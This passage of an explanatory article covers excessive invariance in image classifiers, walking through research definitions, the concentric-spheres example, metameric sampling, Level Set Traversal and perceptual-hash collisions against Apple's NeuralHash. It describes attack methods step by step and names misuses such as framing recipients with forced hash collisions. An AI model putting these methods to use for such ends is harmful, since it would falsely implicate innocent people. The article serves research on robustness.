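# Excessive invariance in image classifiers and training objectives that reduce it

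## What is excessive invariance, and how does it differ from an ordinary adversarial example?

An image classifier is excessively invariant when its output stays the same after the image is changed into a picture of something else. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten "3" that a model classifies correctly. After about 20 of its 784 pixels are changed, people read it as a "5", but the model still outputs "3".

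Most research on deliberately altered images has dealt with the opposite error. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for a person to notice could switch a neural network's output to a wrong class. They also coined the term "adversarial example", according to *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), by Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues. In this kind of failure, the model's output changes when it should stay the same, whereas in the digit example it stays the same when it should change. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), by Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge, treats sensitivity and invariance as complementary sources of error in deep networks. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) uses the terms "under-sensitivity" and "blind spots" for excessive invariance.

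A digit classifier needs some invariance, since it should give the same output for thick and thin strokes, and for a "7" with or without a crossbar. Invariance is excessive when the classifier ignores a change that alters the image's class.

### Classifiers, perturbations and datasets

A neural classifier processes an image in layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, called its activations, and the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The model predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by replacing each logit z_k with exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. Standard training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the training images, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

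Work on invariance also uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(a) of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. For a digit label with ten equally likely values, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The mutual information I(a;b) is the average number of bits by which knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. It equals H(a) − H(a|b), where H(a|b) is the uncertainty about a that remains once b is known. A corner pixel that is black in nearly every digit image has almost no mutual information with the label, while the whole image has nearly all 3.3 bits.

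Researchers measure the size of a change to an image with a norm. The ℓ₂ norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ₀ "norm" counts the pixels that differ, so the change from "3" to "5" above has an ℓ₀ size of about 20. An input's epsilon-ball is the set of all inputs within distance epsilon of it under a chosen norm. Adversarial training uses these balls to make a model less sensitive. At each step, an attack searches the ball around a training image for a point that the model gets wrong, and the model trains on that point with the original label. Certified robustness is stronger, as it requires a mathematical proof that the model's prediction is constant throughout the ball.

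Papers on excessive invariance often use three datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "dog" and "truck". The usual version of ImageNet is far larger, with more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Adversarial training and certification both favour a constant output within a norm ball around each image. A constant output is correct throughout the ball only if the true class is constant there too, which a bound on the norm does not guarantee. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) alters an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation leave the rose hip recognisable, but the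 fourth alteration turns the photograph into a picture of another class.

### The definitions of 2018 and 2020

To say that an image's true class has changed, we need a source of true classes. The literature calls this source the oracle and writes it as a function O from images to labels. In practice, the oracle is a group of people. For *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues asked 40 people to label altered digits. A semantic change alters the oracle's label, while a nuisance change leaves it the same. Whether a change is semantic or nuisance depends on the task. Turning a red "3" blue is a nuisance change for a digit classifier but a semantic change for a colour classifier.

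The model's side of the definition uses the pre-image, the set of all inputs that give the same output. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* defines pre-images at three levels: the activations of a chosen layer, the logits, and the final decision. If two images produce identical activations at that layer, they also produce identical logits and the same decision, because the later layers receive the same input. But images with the same decision can have very different logits, because the decision depends only on which logit is largest. The pre-images are therefore nested, and the largest is that of the decision, which contains every image the model assigns to that class.

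On the 2018 definition, an invariance-based adversarial example is an input x′ that an adversary constructs from a legitimate input x such that

- x′ lies in the pre-image of x, so that G(x′) = G(x), where G may be a hidden layer, the logits or the decision;
- the oracle gives the two inputs different labels, O(x′) ≠ O(x).

The definition sets no limit on the distance between x and x′. A sensitivity-based adversarial example reverses both conditions, so G's output changes while the oracle's label stays the same.

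The definition is stricter at the level of the logits than at the level of the decision. At the level of the decision, an altered image counts even if the model's confidence in "3" falls from 99% to 40%, as long as "3" remains the top class. At the level of the logits, the softmax probabilities have to match exactly, so checking the model's confidence cannot distinguish the altered image from the original. Metameric sampling, the attack introduced with the 2018 definition, produces images that meet this stricter condition.

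Tramèr and colleagues narrowed the definition in 2020. For a correctly classified input x from the data distribution, x′ must lie within the epsilon-ball around x and receive the same final decision from the model but a different label from the oracle. Hidden layers no longer matter. The oracle can also assign a "garbage class" to images that show none of the classes, and the definition excludes any x′ with that label. Covering a "3" with static until nobody can read it therefore doesn't produce an invariance-based adversarial example, even if the model still outputs "3".

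Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, generates many unreadable images of this kind by setting a minimum size for the change instead of a maximum, and by following the model's gradients to keep the original label. Objects in CIFAR-10 photographs turn into coloured noise, but the attacked model keeps its label for every image with close to full confidence. Borji uses a second, independently trained network as a stand-in for human recognition, and it recognises only 48.5% of the images at the largest change. A pilot with five people also suggested that the images are hard to recognise.

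This case is worth treating separately because most classifiers cannot answer "none of these", so every output for an image of noise is equally wrong. When the image shows a clear "5", one of the available answers is correct, but the model gives a different one. The 2018 definition does not settle how to treat the noise image, because its oracle has to choose one of the ordinary classes.

### Whether it is a separate failure

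One can reasonably doubt that the distinction matters much, because the same image can be either kind of adversarial example for the same model, depending on which image the attacker started from. Suppose a model classifies an image of a "5" as a "3". If the attacker made the image from a correctly classified "3", the true class changed while the model's output stayed the same, so it is an invariance-based adversarial example. If the attacker made the identical image from a correctly classified "5", the output changed while the true class stayed the same, so it is a sensitivity-based one.

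Tramèr and colleagues point out a further weakness of the unbounded definition. Any classifier with imperfect accuracy misclassifies some test digit, say a "5" as a "3". That digit and any "3" the model classifies correctly meet both conditions, since they receive the same output but have different true classes. Jacobsen and colleagues require that an algorithm create the altered input, in order to exclude errors that occur without an adversary. But an algorithm that ignores its input and always returns the misclassified "5" would technically satisfy that requirement. Without a bound, then, the existence of invariance-based adversarial examples shows only that the classifier makes mistakes.

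The bound rules out the trivial attack of using any misclassified "5" from the test set. Two digits by different writers usually differ in far more than 20 pixels, so such a "5" lies outside the small ball around a given "3". The attacker has to find a "5" close to that particular "3", and whether one exists depends on the "3", the norm and epsilon. Adversarial training and certification call for a constant output within this same ball, so the bound also places the failure in a region that other researchers already care about.

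The bound does not make the two types exclusive. An image may lie within epsilon of both a "3" and a "5", and the argument from the starting point still holds. The bound does reveal a difference in which errors a robustness test counts. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorted the definitions then in use by what they compare with the model's output on the altered image: "prediction change" uses the model's output on the original image, "corrupted instance" uses the true class of the original, and "error region" uses the true class of the altered image. The table applies all three to an original "3" that the model classifies correctly.

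| Altered image shows | Model's output | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | no error | no error | no error |
| 3 | 5 | error | error | error |
| 5 | 3 | no error | no error | error |
| 5 | 5 | error | error | no error |

The definitions agree as long as the altered image still shows a "3". Diochnos and colleagues use "truth proximity" for the condition that every input close to x has the same true class as x. Once the ball around x is large enough to contain a "5", a model that overlooks the new digit passes under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, while a model that correctly recognises it fails.

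Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme example of this reversal. Working with strings of bits, they compare two definitions of robustness over the ball of inputs an attacker can reach from a given string. "Exact in the ball" robustness requires the model to match the true label at every point in the ball, while "constant in the ball" robustness requires it to output the centre's label throughout. One of their examples is the parity function, which depends on whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even, so flipping any chosen bit changes the true label. If an attacker may flip even one bit, the true parity function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, meaning that it counts as failing on every input, even though it never gives a wrong answer and its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero.

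Both theoretical papers favour the error-region definition, which checks the altered input's own label. Under that definition, excessive invariance is not a new category of error, because a misread "5" is an error however the attacker produced it. But the check requires labels that nobody has. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the definition "typically not measurable" for this reason and adopts the corrupted-instance definition instead. Most practical benchmarks have done the same, which leaves the case in the third row of the table unexamined.

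Some recent work excludes that case by definition. Muthukumar and colleagues require an adversarial perturbation to preserve the true label, so the altered "3" cannot be adversarial with respect to the original. Under their definition, it is an input that the model gets wrong, adversarial at its own location with a perturbation of zero. But they state that robust accuracy measures stability, not correctness, and that requiring more stability than the task allows can produce incorrect predictions. The term "excessive invariance" is most useful for naming errors that a stability test misses.

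### Two extreme classifiers

The simplest example of excessive invariance is a classifier that gives the same output for every input. Jacobsen and colleagues use it to show that stability alone does not make a classifier useful. No perturbation can change the output, so sensitivity-based attacks always fail, and it is trivial to prove that the prediction is constant within a ball of any radius. But the pre-image of that output is the entire input space, so any correctly classified image can be changed into any other image without changing the decision. They conclude that assessing robustness requires considering accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together, whereas earlier discussions had weighed only accuracy against robustness.

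The constant classifier is right only a tenth of the time on ten balanced classes, so measuring accuracy is enough to detect its failure. To justify measuring invariance separately, we need an example of a model with high accuracy and low sensitivity that still ignores something important.

Linear classifiers show why low sensitivity does not rule out excessive invariance. Let the logits be Ax, where x is the image as a list of pixel values and A is a matrix. A change Δ to the image changes the logits by AΔ. The largest singular value of A is the greatest factor by which A can stretch any change, so it limits how far a change of a given length can move the logits. Invariance depends instead on the null space of A, the set of all changes Δ for which AΔ = 0. As Jacobsen and colleagues note, the largest and smallest singular values of a general matrix are independent of each other. Shrinking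 the largest one to make the logits more stable can therefore leave the null space unchanged.

For MNIST, a matrix that maps 784 pixel values to ten logits has a null space of at least 774 dimensions. Most of these dimensions are no cause for concern, because many directions in pixel space carry nothing that people care about. But suppose we subtract a "3" from a "5" and split the difference into a part in the null space and a remainder from a space of at most ten dimensions. Adding only the null-space part to the "3" leaves all ten logits unchanged. If the oracle, here a human observer, labels the result a "5", it is an invariance-based adversarial example at the level of the logits.

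### Concentric spheres

For photographs and digits, the oracle's answer always rests on human judgement. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, devised a task where a formula determines the answer. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to determine which. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* uses this task to define semantic and nuisance changes exactly. Rotating a point about the centre is a nuisance change because the point stays on its sphere. Rescaling it from length 1 to length 1.3 moves it to the other sphere, so that change is semantic. An ideal classifier computes the input's length and compares it with the midpoint, 1.15.

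Jacobsen and colleagues study a slightly defective version that computes the length from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It outputs "inner" if this length is below a threshold b and "outer" otherwise. They set b halfway between the largest such length among the inner training points and the smallest among the outer ones, which puts b above 1. The classifier is almost perfectly accurate on random test points because the ten omitted coordinates usually contribute very little to the full length.

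A typical point on the inner sphere has a squared length of 1, spread evenly over 500 coordinates. The 490 coordinates the classifier uses contribute 0.98 of this, and the ten it omits contribute 10/500 = 0.02, so the omitted part has length √0.02, or about 0.14. A point on the outer sphere has a squared length of 1.3² = 1.69. To move the point there without changing the used coordinates, an attacker must increase the squared length of the omitted part to 1.69 − 0.98 = 0.71, which is a length of about 0.84. Scaling it up from 0.14 to 0.84 moves the point by about 0.70. The point's true class is now "outer", but the classifier still outputs "inner" because the coordinates it uses have not changed.

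This attack cannot work in the other direction. A correctly classified outer point has a length of more than b in its used coordinates alone. Even if the attacker sets all ten omitted coordinates to zero, the total length stays above b, which is greater than 1, so the point cannot reach the inner sphere.

Sensitivity-based attacks show the opposite pattern and succeed only on the outer sphere. Starting from an outer point, the attacker shrinks the used coordinates until their length falls just below b and enlarges the omitted ones to keep the total length at 1.3. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the output switches to "inner". With b at 1.13, a typical outer point needs a change of about 0.48. The attack is impossible from an inner point, because the point's total length is 1, so the length of its used coordinates can't reach b. Since each type of attack succeeds on only one sphere,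 Jacobsen and colleagues infer that a full account of the model's failures requires both.

That inference needs a qualification, because both attacks end at points on the outer sphere whose used coordinates have a length below b. The classifier gets no other points on either sphere wrong, so the two attacks reach the same defect in different ways, as the argument from the starting point would suggest. The practical lesson still holds, because a tester who had only inner points and ran only sensitivity-based attacks that stayed on the sphere would find no error at any radius and would report a perfectly robust model. Jacobsen and colleagues add that the risk of such an oversight grows when the test data come mostly from one of the two spheres.

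Whether invariance-based adversarial examples exist on the spheres also depends on epsilon. The shortest path from the inner to the outer sphere is straight outward, a distance of 0.3. If epsilon is smaller than that, no epsilon-ball around a data point contains a point of the other class, so these adversarial examples cannot exist. The attack through the omitted coordinates moves the point more than twice as far as the shortest path.

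A designer left those ten coordinates out on purpose, but networks that learn the task from data can develop a milder form of the same defect. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the input, it outputs "inner" when Σ αᵢzᵢ² is less than 1, with one learned coefficient αᵢ for each of the 500 axes. Leaving a coordinate out corresponds to a coefficient of zero. The network is correct everywhere only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.69, about 0.59, and 1. If a coefficient is below 0.59, a point on that axis can move straight out from the inner sphere to the outer sphere without changing the output from "inner". When the network trained on a continuous stream of new points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range. When it trained on a fixed set of one million points, well over half were too high or too low,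 but the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the wrong coefficients because their effects largely cancel out in the sum for a typical point.

A more conventional network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, also made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for its worst mistakes and plotted its decisions on a plane through two of the directions they found. Within that plane, the network classified the entire outer circle as "inner". Wherever it also classifies the inner circle correctly, moving a point 0.3 straight outward, the smallest move that changes the point's true class, does not change the network's output.

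## How can an attacker change what an image shows while the output stays the same?

In the spheres task, an attacker could change the ten coordinates that the classifier didn't use, and the output would stay the same. A trained image classifier has no comparable set of ignored pixels. Every layer mixes the numbers it receives, and many layers also discard information, for example by setting all negative activations to zero. An attacker therefore has to find out which changes to the image leave the output the same. Jacobsen and colleagues did this by building a classifier that keeps all the information in the image until the final decision. Other methods work on ordinary networks by following gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the output.

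### Metameric sampling

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* introduced the fully invertible RevNet, a classifier that maps each image to a list of as many numbers as the image contains. Running the network backwards on that list recovers the exact image. In its simplest form, a building block of the network splits the incoming numbers into two halves, a and b, leaves a unchanged, and replaces b with b + f(a), where f is a small neural network. The block can be undone by computing f(a) again from the unchanged a and subtracting it. This doesn't require inverting f, so f can be as complicated as the designer likes.

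In a task with C classes, C of the outputs serve as the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues call these the semantic variables, z_s, and the rest the nuisance variables, z_n. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, there are ten semantic variables and 774 nuisance variables. The classifier bases its decision on z_s and ignores z_n, but z_n may still contain information about the class.

The invertible network was a respectable classifier for its time, though some way behind the better conventional ones. This matters because results from a poor classifier would mean little. Its top prediction was wrong for 29.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50, a widely used conventional network, and 30.4% for the smaller ResNet-18.

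The attack on this network is called metameric sampling, after "metamer", the term for an input that differs from another but produces the same activations. Suppose the attacker has an image of a "3" and an image of a "5". The attacker runs both through the network, takes z_s from the "3" and z_n from the "5", joins them into one list, and runs the network backwards on it:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s from the "3", z_n from the "5").

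When the network receives x_met, it computes exactly the list that the attacker put together. Its logits, probabilities and decision are therefore the same as for the original "3". The attack takes a single backward pass, with no trial and error.

The algebra guarantees the output of x_met but not its appearance. In the networks that Jacobsen and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy, x_met looked like the "5". It would have been a "3" in the handwriting of the "5" if z_s had held everything that distinguishes one digit from another, and z_n only such things as slant and stroke width. Instead, the nuisance variables mostly determined how the image looked, so an attacker could give any digit the logits of any other. The same happened on ImageNet, where the image took on the content of a different photograph while all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. Some of these images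 had coloured blotches, but most looked close to natural photographs. The evidence consists of sample images, including a randomly drawn batch, and the paper gives no success rate.

A classifier can have this failure and still achieve high test accuracy. In an ordinary picture of a "5", both z_s and z_n reflect the "5", so a classifier that uses only z_s gets the right answer. The attack creates a combination of z_s and z_n that the training data never contained. Jacobsen and colleagues note that metamers would follow the distribution of real images if z_s and z_n were statistically independent, but the results on MNIST show that these two variables are far from independent. Metameric sampling also places no limit on how far x_met lies from the "3", so the images it produces may not meet the bounded definition of 2020.

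For digits and photographs, people judge by eye whether the class has changed. To test the attack on data where a formula gives the true class, Jacobsen and colleagues used the concentric spheres again, this time in 100 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 10. A fully invertible RevNet trained on 500,000 points classified another 100,000 without error. They then trained a second classifier on only z_n, the numbers that the main classifier ignored. It was also 100% accurate, so those numbers were enough to determine the class.

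Jacobsen and colleagues then plotted the decisions of both classifiers on a plane through a data point and one of its metamers. On that plane, a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the main classifier's prediction, although the spheres are at least 9 units apart. The classifier on z_n did not make this mistake. Since both classifiers had learned from the same points, they conclude that a shortage of data cannot explain the failure. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier on z_n, because they chose the plane to expose the main classifier's failure and report no similar search for planes on which the classifier on z_n fails.

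### Matching the logits of an ordinary network

One might suspect that these results are a quirk of invertible networks. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore attacked a standard ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. Such a network cannot run backwards, so they approximated the attack by gradient descent on the pixels. They recorded the 1,000 logits G(x) of one image x and started from a different image x̃. At each step they measured the mismatch between the two sets of logits,

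L = (1/1000) Σ (G(x)ₖ − G(x̃)ₖ)²,

and adjusted the pixels of x̃ to reduce it. After 3,000 steps, the logits of the two images agreed approximately, while x̃ still showed its original subject. The attack set no limit on how far the pixels could move.

The technique goes back to Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), who called the altered images "feature adversaries" in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They took a "source" image and a "guide" image and searched for a small change to the source that brought its activations at a chosen layer as close as possible to the guide's. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the result still looked like the source. In a test on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network never gave the altered image the source's class and gave it the guide's class in 95% of cases. For several other networks, the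 latter figure was between 97% and 100%.

The altered image resembled the guide in its activations as well as its label. Sabour and colleagues looked up the training images with the most similar activations to each. For 71% of the pairs on the first network, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. The altered image's activations were therefore typical of the guide's class.

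Sabour and colleagues described their result as a small change to the source image that has a large effect on the activations. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the same construction as a complete change to the guide image that has no effect on the logits, and they state that the two attacks are equivalent. The ResNet-152 experiment therefore confirms that very different pictures can have nearly identical logits in a conventional network. But it does not reveal a weakness separate from the known sensitivity to small perturbations, because an attack that exploits that sensitivity produces the same images.

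Later work extended the matching procedure to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that very different images can have nearly the same embedding, the list of activations that represents the whole image, and therefore get the same class. The procedure could even start from random pixels. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) applies the procedure to medical images.

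In *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, Li and Short (2024) extended the idea of a null space from linear classifiers to nonlinear networks. On MNIST and similar datasets, they combined an image of a hidden class with components that don't affect the network's output. The combined image looked like something else to people, but the network still classified it as the hidden class.

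### Level Set Traversal

The methods so far produce a second image with the same output, but they don't examine the images in between. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues studied those images in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, using an algorithm called Level Set Traversal. A level set is all the inputs to which the network assigns the same confidence for a given class. The algorithm changes a source image in small steps towards a target image of another class, and tries to keep the network's confidence in the source's class high throughout.

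Suppose the source shows a goose and the target a Scottish terrier. Each round of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Subtract the current image from the target to get the difference Δ.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the label "goose". It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ⊥ = Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g.
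4. Move the current image by 1% of Δ⊥.
5. Add a small correction in the direction opposite to g, limited to 0.002 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, to win back any confidence lost in the previous step.
6. Stop if the confidence in "goose" has fallen more than 0.2 below its initial value. Otherwise start the next round, up to a total of 400.

A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged, just as walking along a contour line keeps a hiker at the same height. This restriction barely limits the attacker, because it rules out only one direction among the roughly 150,000 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph. If every step covered the full 1% of the remaining distance to the target image, 100 steps would reduce that distance to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what it was. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the typical pixel difference from the target was 0.141 after 100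 steps, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300, which is almost exactly that rate, so keeping the network's output at "goose" hardly slowed the approach to the terrier image.

The correction in step 5 matters because the level set is curved, so even a step at right angles to the gradient can drift off it. When Balasubramanian and colleagues left the correction out, the final images were about twelve times as far from their targets as with it. A correction a tenth of the usual size was enough to restore the result.

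In the goose example, the last image looks like a terrier to a person, but the network assigned high confidence to "goose" at every step. The procedure also worked for every pairing of five photographs from five classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues then ran it on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five random targets each. They tested ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S, each in an ordinary version and a version adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

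| Network | Typical pixel difference from target | Largest pixel difference from target | Confidence on source image | Average confidence on straight path | Average confidence in triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
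| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical difference is the root mean square over all pixels, and all confidences are for the source's class. The "straight path" column covers the images on the straight line between the source and the final image, which are blends of the two. The algorithm may follow a curved route, so the high confidence along the straight line was a separate finding. Confidence drops quickly beyond the final image. Balasubramanian and colleagues found such a line for targets of every class they tried, so they describe the region of high confidence as star-like, with the source at the centre and a very large number of arms.

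The final images are also targeted adversarial examples of the terrier photograph, meaning altered images that the network assigns to a class of the attacker's choosing. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image differs from the terrier photograph by at most 0.046, or about 12 on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker could have reached the same image by starting from the terrier and looking for a small change that produces the output "goose". The final image is much further from the goose image, far outside any epsilon-ball that researchers use for adversarial training. The new finding is the unbroken path to the final image, since that image alone is another example of the familiar sensitivity to small changes.

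Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether conventional targeted attacks also yield such paths. For 1,000 pairs of images, they attacked one image until the network gave it the class of the other, then measured the confidence in that class along the straight line between the attacked image and the other one. Confidence was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between. The two ends could still belong to the same region if a path that isn't straight connects them. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes straight lines between inputs that cross a stretch of high loss, and shows that a detour through one optimised intermediate image can avoid it, even though the images along both routes look much alike. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) points out that the boundary of a connected region can still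 pass close to natural images, so being connected does not protect the images inside it.

Adversarial training had mixed effects. It made small changes less effective, since the final images for the trained networks differ from their targets by 0.75 or more at some pixel, far beyond the 4/255 used in training. For the adversarially trained DeiT-S, traces of the source remained visible in the final image, although it still looked much more like the target. But for ResNet-50, the region of high confidence grew wider. The "triangle" column gives the average confidence over blends of the source and two final images made from it. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83, even though the confidence on the source itself was lower.

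Part of that rise could come from the final images being further from their targets, because confidence is more easily kept high across triangles that reach less far into other classes. But when the algorithm ran for only 200 steps on the ordinary ResNet-50, it stopped at a typical distance of 0.052 from the target, further than on the adversarially trained version, and the triangle confidence was 0.70. Distance therefore does not account for the whole rise to 0.83. For DeiT-S, however, the triangle confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.59, so these data do not show that adversarial training always widens the region.

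### Large changes that keep the label

Level Set Traversal needs a target image. The attack behind Borji's unreadable images does not, and only requires the image to change a great deal. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, write the same idea as an optimisation problem. For an image x with label y, they look for an x′ that solves

minimise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ δ,

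where J is the classification loss and δ is large. Borji, who had published the basic idea in 2022, pushes the image back out whenever a step brings it closer than the minimum distance.

Reducing the loss on a correctly classified photograph ruins the image because of the size of the steps. In the main variant, each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so nearly every pixel changes by the same fixed amount even when the gradient is tiny. Over hundreds of steps, these changes add up to a pattern that people see as noise but the network classifies with high confidence under the original label. Some variants also average the gradient over earlier steps, which smooths the path and usually makes the attack more reliable.

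Nie and colleagues tested four variants of the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, with a perturbation size of 80 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacked network still labelled between 43.5% and 94.4% of the images correctly, depending on the network and the variant. Other networks recognised at most 3.8% of the same images, so whatever remained of the original object was specific to the attacked network. Nie and colleagues infer that a network's decision regions extend too far from the training data and should be smaller.

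They assume that people cannot recognise the images, and Borji tested this in a pilot with five people. The participants chose a class for each picture or answered "cannot tell". On unaltered photographs they were right 85% of the time. At the largest change their accuracy was 8%, and they chose "cannot tell" in 83% of cases, while the attacked network still gave the correct label for every image. The 8% is based on only 12 judgements, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0% to 25%. Random noise of the same overall size reduced human accuracy to 5%, so the attack was no better than plain noise at hiding the object from people. Unlike the noisy images, the attacked images still get the original label from the network with high confidence.

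Adversarial training did not stop this attack. Borji tested an adversarially trained network that kept 45% accuracy under a standard small-perturbation attack, and the large-perturbation attack succeeded on every image. This is expected because the attack changes images far more than adversarial training does. Borji also found that checks on the network's confidence miss such images, and that attackers who know about a detector based on internal activations can evade it.

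A metamer of a "3" can show a clear "5", but most of these pictures belong in the garbage class, which the bounded definition of 2020 excludes. They support the narrower conclusion that a classifier can be highly confident in a class when the picture contains no recognisable member of it.

### What an attacker could gain

An attacker who can change an image while keeping the output fixed can make a system report something that is not there. The usual example of an adversarial attack is the opposite error, in which a system misses an object that is there, such as a self-driving system that fails to notice a car. Nie and colleagues compare reporting an absent object to a false alarm, and suggest that such an image could pass as an authorised user in a face-recognition system. *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*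 (2024), which studies robots that navigate using images and language, notes that if an image has the same internal representation as a stop sign, the model will treat it as a stop sign.

The best-documented cases come from perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image, and it should stay the same under nuisance changes such as resizing or compression. Online services compare these codes with those of known illegal images. The method fails when two pictures of different things share a code, which is called a collision. Although a hash function is not a classifier, a collision has the same structure as an invariance-based adversarial example, in that images with different content produce the same output.

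In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, which was meant to find known child abuse images on users' devices before they reached its cloud storage. A neural network summarises the image in 128 numbers, and a fixed calculation turns these into a 96-bit code. On 18 August, the security expert Schneier reported in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that outsiders had already reconstructed the algorithm and produced a first collision, meaning two different images with the same code. A day later, the computer-vision company Roboflow described in *neuralhash collisions* (2021) two pairs of different ImageNet pictures that shared a code though nobody had altered them.

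Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how often an attacker could force a collision. They used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs as a harmless substitute for the list of illegal images. They then tried to alter 10,000 ImageNet photographs so that each would receive a code from that list, and succeeded with 90.8% of them. Many of the altered photographs contained patches of colour, often hard to notice. As with feature adversaries, one can describe the result as a small change to the harmless photograph or as a complete change to the listed one. The second description explains the harm, because the system treats the altered photograph as if it showed what the listed one shows.

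Struppek and colleagues discuss several uses for such collisions. Someone could send harmless-looking pictures to innocent people so that the system reports the recipients. A large number of false matches could overwhelm the human reviewers. A government could alter pictures circulating among its critics to match entries in the database, then use the matches to identify people who have those pictures on their phones.

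A collision alone would not have gotten an Apple user reported. According to 9to5Mac, Apple said that an account would need to pass a threshold of 30 matches. A second hash function, which Apple kept secret and ran on its own servers, would then check the pictures, and a person would review them. Adding a second function makes sense if collisions rarely transfer between networks, and results from classifiers suggest that they rarely do. Nie and colleagues' heavily perturbed images almost never kept their label on a different network. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified about half of their feature adversaries but usually did not assign them the guide image's class. Neither result directly concerns hash functions, however.

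*Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) concludes that existing perceptual hash functions are probably not robust enough for scanning on users' own devices. Apple withdrew its proposal for such scanning after strong criticism. According to *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), NeuralHash is still on Apple devices for an undisclosed purpose. The paper also reports new collisions between visibly different pictures of human faces.

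## Why does standard training leave information about the class unused?

Metameric sampling can turn a "3" into a "5" because the variables a classifier ignores still contain information that distinguishes the two digits. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this unused information to the cross-entropy loss, which can fall almost to zero while a network uses only some of the features that reveal the class. Other researchers place more emphasis on the order in which networks learn features, or on the training data.

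### A loss that is already close to zero

The label of a digit carries only 3.32 bits, so the mutual information between the label and the logits, I(y;z_s), cannot exceed that figure. Reducing the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on this quantity. Measured in bits, the cross-entropy L is at least H(y|z_s), the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who makes the best possible use of the logits. Since I(y;z_s) = H(y) − H(y|z_s), it follows that

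I(y;z_s) ≥ H(y) − L.

With a loss of 1 bit, the logits contain at least 2.32 bits of information about the class, and with a loss of 0.1 bits, they contain at least 3.22. As the loss approaches zero, this lower bound approaches the maximum of 3.32 bits. The logits then identify the class of every training image, but they need not depend on every feature that could identify it.

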